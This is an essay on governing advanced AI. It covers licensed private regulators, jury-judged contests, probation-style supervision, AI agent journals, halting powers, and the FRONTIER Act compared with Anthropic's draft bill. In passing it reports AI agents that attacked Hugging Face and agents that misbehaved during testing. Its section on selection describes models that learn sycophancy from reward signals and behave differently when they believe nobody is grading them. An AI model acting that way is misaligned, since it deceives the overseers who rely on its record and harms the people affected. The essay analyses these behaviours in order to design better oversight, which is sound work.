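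The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It then licenses private regulators, either businesses or non-profits, that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry must hire one. The regulator can inspect the company, impose technical requirements and fine it. Companies may switch regulators, so regulators compete to be cheaper and less disruptive. The government keeps testing their results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

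Hadfield and Clark describe how a government could address the danger that someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. It would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose specialists try to make models misbehave. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would re-examine the companies often and make its criteria more precise as it learned.

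A government that licensed competing private regulators might supervise five or ten of them instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that cheated, and investors would have a reason to fund better testing methods. Countries wouldn't need to agree on one set of rules, because each could license the regulators it trusted, and a developer could hire one that several countries accepted.

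*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of the proposal, describes the mixed history of private regulation. Since the 1970s, credit rating agencies have taken most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate, and financial regulators have written the ratings into their rules. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. American law had largely protected them from lawsuits over bad ratings, and a 2006 statute barred officials from regulating their methods. Officials couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approved status, because too many rules depended on its ratings.

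A programme for medical devices is more encouraging. Private auditors inspect a manufacturer once on behalf of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and officials watch some of the inspections. An auditor would find it harder to win over five governments than one. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers like the programme, but not that it has made devices safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell whether it had.

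Hadfield and Clark's proposal suits driverless cars and hiring software better than frontier models. They concede that an industry of two or three companies can't support a competitive market in regulators. Outcomes are also harder to measure for frontier models, since officials can count car crashes but can't wait for epidemics before judging a regulator. In the biological weapons example, the panel therefore judges the quality of the tests rather than their results in the world, and the government still needs experts who can judge the tests well.

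### Contests with human judges

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested choosing AI systems through an open contest. His "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" (2025) proposes this for jobs that require far more judgements than people have time to make. Anyone may enter a system, and each system answers every question. A human jury then carefully answers a small random sample of the questions. The systems that agree most closely with the jury earn rewards and have the most influence over the remaining answers.

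One application is dividing money among free software projects, which build on one another. Sharing the credit fairly requires estimating how much each project owes to every other project it uses. There are tens of thousands of these links, far too many for a jury to examine, but it can examine a few hundred.

The jury chooses the winners through its answers, the list of questions limits what the winners may decide, and a later jury can take away their influence. No company is entitled to keep its position, and nobody has to understand how the winning system works.

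Spot checks catch frequent small errors much more reliably than rare disasters. A system that makes a serious error in one case out of 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 random checks without a fault (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 5% chance of passing 300. If it errs in one case out of 100,000, the jury would need about 300,000 checks to bring that chance down to 5%. Jurors could concentrate on the cases that look dangerous, but an entrant could learn to recognise those cases too.

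Luck also distorts a contest with many entrants. If 100 equally good systems each answer 90% of questions correctly, the best score on a test of 100 questions will average about 97%. The organisers may think they have found an exceptional system. It would score about 90% on a second test with new questions, so they should always run one.

The contest rewards agreement with the jury, including its prejudices. That is appropriate for a question about what people value, but for a question of fact, the organisers should also check some of the jury's judgments against what later happens.

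### Supervising AI like staff

People usually control a machine by testing it before they accept it. That works for a lift, which should do the same thing next year as it did in the test. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that such testing won't be enough for AI systems that change and meet situations nobody predicted. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compares these systems to junior officials, whom an organisation trains and tests but also keeps re-evaluating through probation, supervision, audit, and promotion or removal.

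Danzig doesn't specify how each stage would work for AI, but a benefits office could apply them roughly as follows. During probation, the system drafts decisions and an official signs each one. It then decides simple claims alone, while a supervisor handles unusual ones. Auditors reopen a random sample of finished cases. Depending on the system's record, the office gives it harder claims, removes some of its permissions or stops using it. The office chooses the system and limits it with a list of permissions, which managers can shorten at any time, provided they still employ people who can do the work.

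An AI system can build up a track record much faster than a person. If it makes 3,000 decisions without a serious error, managers can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate is below one in 1,000. A caseworker might need years to make that many decisions. But people still have to check the AI's decisions, and at ten minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours.

AI models differ from staff in ways that affect both probation and dismissal. A company may update its model every few months, and the new version has no record, so an office that skips another probation is trusting it because it shares the old version's name. A model's bad habit also affects more cases than an official's would, because every copy of the model has it. Dismissing the model removes all the copies at once, which can empty a whole department in a day.

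Promoting an AI system is harder, because a good record in small matters may not carry over to large ones. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay inspired by Danzig's paper, notes that a system's behaviour in one situation doesn't always predict its behaviour in the next. Even if it did, greater responsibility would require a longer record. If one error can do 100 times as much damage after a promotion, the error rate must be 100 times lower to keep the expected damage the same. If managers had accepted one serious error in 1,000 decisions, they could now accept only one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the system meets that standard, they would need about 300,000 decisions without a serious error.

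Danzig worried most that society has to develop systems for supervising AI in a fraction of the centuries that armed forces took to develop theirs for supervising people. He also thought that society was spending far too little on training the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who would do the supervising.

### AI institutions with appeals

AI systems may also hold authority over one another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam published in November 2026, starts from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. Törnberg concludes that agents that work together will form institutions whether or not anyone designs them, so people should design them well.

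The main example is a scientific journal for AI agents. An agent's operator earns credits when the agent reviews other papers competently, and spends credits when it submits its own. Agents become editors by building a record of good decisions, and lose that authority if their decisions get worse. The journal records each decision with its reasons, and an author can appeal to independent reviewers who can overturn it. People set the research priorities and decide which risks are acceptable. They also remain accountable for the agents they run, since an agent that loses its reputation can come back under another name.

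Törnberg runs an experimental journal of this kind, MoltJournal, and proposes to test such rules by giving matched groups of agents the same work under different institutions. This is an advantage over research on human institutions, where nobody can rerun a country's history under different rules. The paper reports no results from these tests, and Törnberg stresses that lessons from human institutions may not hold for agents.

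Authority based on performance has its own dangers. Törnberg warns that editors may conform to whatever the measure rewards, that early winners may keep accumulating power, and that appeals may repeat the original bias if the people or agents who hear them aren't independent.

Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because authors have a reason to appeal a wrongful rejection but not a wrongful acceptance. Suppose editors reject 10% of good papers and accept 10% of bad ones. If every rejected author appeals to an independent panel that is right 90% of the time, wrongful rejections fall to 1% of good papers, but wrongful acceptances don't fall. In AI safety, wrongful approval is usually the more dangerous mistake, so somebody needs a reason to challenge approvals. Törnberg would provide one by rewarding agents that repeat published experiments and find faults in them.

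### When selection rewards appearances

Licences, contests, promotions and editorships go to whoever scores best on some measure. A score reflects both real quality and skill at looking good to the person or program that gives it. The more candidates differ in that skill, the weaker a high score is as evidence of quality.

Suppose each system's score is its real quality plus its skill at looking good, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and skill at looking good vary equally, quality accounts for half of the winner's lead, and the winner's real quality is on average 2.51/√2 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If skill at looking good has three times the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for only a tenth of the lead, and the winner's real quality is on average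 2.51/√10 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

The table shows the winner's average advantage, measured in standard deviations of real quality.

| Systems compared | Gain in quality, equal spread | Gain in quality, looking good varies three times as much | Gain in looking good, same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Choosing the top scorer still helps in every row, but it can do worse than a random draw if looking good comes at the expense of quality, as when a company moves its best engineers from safety work to preparing for inspections. If looking good has three times the spread of quality and the correlation between them is −0.5, the best scorer of 100 would be about half a standard deviation below average in quality.

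Using several tests helps if each rewards a different kind of showmanship. Averaging four such tests raises the gain in the 100-system case from 0.8 to 1.4. If the same trick works on all four tests, averaging them is no better than using one.

Training is a form of selection, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour its grader scores highly. If impressing the grader raises a model's score, training may teach the model to do that instead of its job. This is partly how GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward signals.

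A model that has learned to please graders may do excellent work throughout its probation but work differently when it believes nobody is grading it. This is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise AI like staff, because more probation of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Auditors could disguise their test cases as ordinary work, or they could return to old decisions a year later and check what happened to the people affected, since those outcomes are harder to fake than a good impression.

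Regulators face a similar temptation, and giving in to it leads to capture, in which the companies they are meant to oversee come to control them. A private regulator looks good to its clients by causing them little trouble. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that the rating agency S&P recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Public regulators can fail in the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Government investigators had warned for years that the FAA's supervision of manufacturers focused on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of critical systems. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work and reviewed only nine of them in a year. When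 FAA staff recommended removing a Boeing administrator, their managers overruled them.

In Gujarat, pollution auditors became much more honest when a lottery assigned them to factories. Assigning AI regulators by lottery would end their need to please the companies they regulate, but it would also end the competition between regulators that Hadfield and Clark want. As a compromise, each AI company could choose its main regulator, while the government assigned a second one by lottery to repeat a sample of the tests. A main regulator whose findings were regularly more favourable than the second regulator's would lose its licence.

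### The power to halt a model

The most direct way to withdraw power from an AI system is to stop it. A law that allows this has to specify who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long, and who reviews the order.

A developer can act fastest, but it loses the most by stopping. OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving in June 2026 and let the test continue. A government official has no product to protect, but might use the power to punish a company that had offended the president, or spare one that had donated to the right campaign. Judges are better placed to resist both pressures. However, they need time to hear arguments, and few know much about AI.

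A longer halt should require stronger evidence. Suppose a halt costs a company and its customers $50 million a day and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster if the warning were true. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.15% chance of being true. The threshold rises to 1.5% for a 30-day halt and about 18% for a year-long one. A credible but unconfirmed report could therefore justify stopping a model for a weekend while experts investigate, but not banning it.

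The harm from a halt also depends on what is halted. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, losing mainly time and the cost of idle computers. If a hospital relies on a model to read scans, halting that model could harm patients immediately. The law could therefore accept weaker evidence for pausing a training run than for withdrawing a service. It could also allow smaller steps, such as cutting a model's access to the internet.

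### Two federal bills

The main proposal in Congress for a halting power is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July. The bill went to committee in the House. On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in confidence.

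The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ mainly in who decides, and their thresholds for catastrophic risk are nearly the same. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same figures but also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

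| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Evidence | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one for a provisional order | Proof to the court of a foreseeable, imminent risk |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use |
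| Outside evaluators | Need a licence to assess the largest developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and in June The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic was fighting the blacklisting in court. A company with that experience would hesitate to let one cabinet member switch off its products.

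But the draft makes a halt very hard to obtain. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce must present its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court doesn't have to defer to either. The court must consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

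Time is the other difficulty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work in 13 hours. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but only if officials have a case ready. Evaluators must tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so one who noticed a danger early in a long assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

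The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill also covers internal use, which is important because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. The bill's weakness is that it relies on an official whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The written finding helps with this because it gives a court something specific to test.

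The best arrangement would combine the two. The Secretary could halt a model for a few days on a written finding, and a court would decide on any longer halt by weighing the harm of stopping the model against the harm of letting it run. Either bill may not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because officials would have struggled to show that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. That is a reason to let them order small, brief restrictions at a lower threshold.

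The bills also differ on the evaluators who would supply much of the evidence. Hadfield and Clark rely on a licence that the government can revoke to keep private regulators honest. The draft from Clark's own company has no such licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Companies may pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to give the result the client prefers.

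The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to be licensed and requires an annual public report on whether they remain independent of the industry. But the newsletter Policy Gradients notes that only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Other large developers would need a certificate that they comply with a framework of their choice.

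The bill's earlier June version would have protected licensed evaluators from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That is an unfortunate idea, given the experience with credit rating agencies. The June version would also have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year to run the licensing system, as LawAI noted. An online critique of the July bill argues in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Without enough staff, that office could be as overstretched as the FAA inspector who reviewed nine of nearly 400 people.

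Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better rules on company security and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

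The draft's rigidity may be a worse fault than its high bar for a halt. It gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A power to halt AI could itself become an error that nobody can correct. The Roman Republic tried to prevent a similar problem with emergency power by appointing each dictator for a particular crisis and for no more than six months. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

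Modern legislatures use sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. They work only if renewal is a real decision. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, so the person who holds the power decides whether to keep it. More than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, presidents were still renewing it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when both houses voted to end the one he had declared at the Mexican border.

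Legislators may also renew a power out of caution. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms for renewing them. The expiry dates forced Congress to debate the powers again, but few politicians want to be the one who let a safeguard lapse before the next attack. They would be just as reluctant to let a safeguard against a dangerous AI model lapse.

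Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a requirement that rises further, to 70% and then 80%, so that even a small minority could eventually end an emergency.

A rule for AI could follow the same pattern. A halt would expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it, and each extension would require new evidence, such as the results of tests run during the halt. The official who issued the order couldn't renew it alone. The developer would have to give the testers access, because otherwise it could prevent an extension by blocking the tests. If the danger proved real and lasting, the government should have to replace the emergency order with an ordinary rule that the developer could challenge.

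Sunset clauses are useful for any part of an AI law that prevents correction, such as an override of state laws. The June version of the FRONTIER Act limited its override to three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, so Congress would have had to reconsider it in light of experience. Sunset clauses are less suitable for the whole system of oversight, because if it expired on a fixed date, a company that wanted no oversight would only have to block the vote to renew it.
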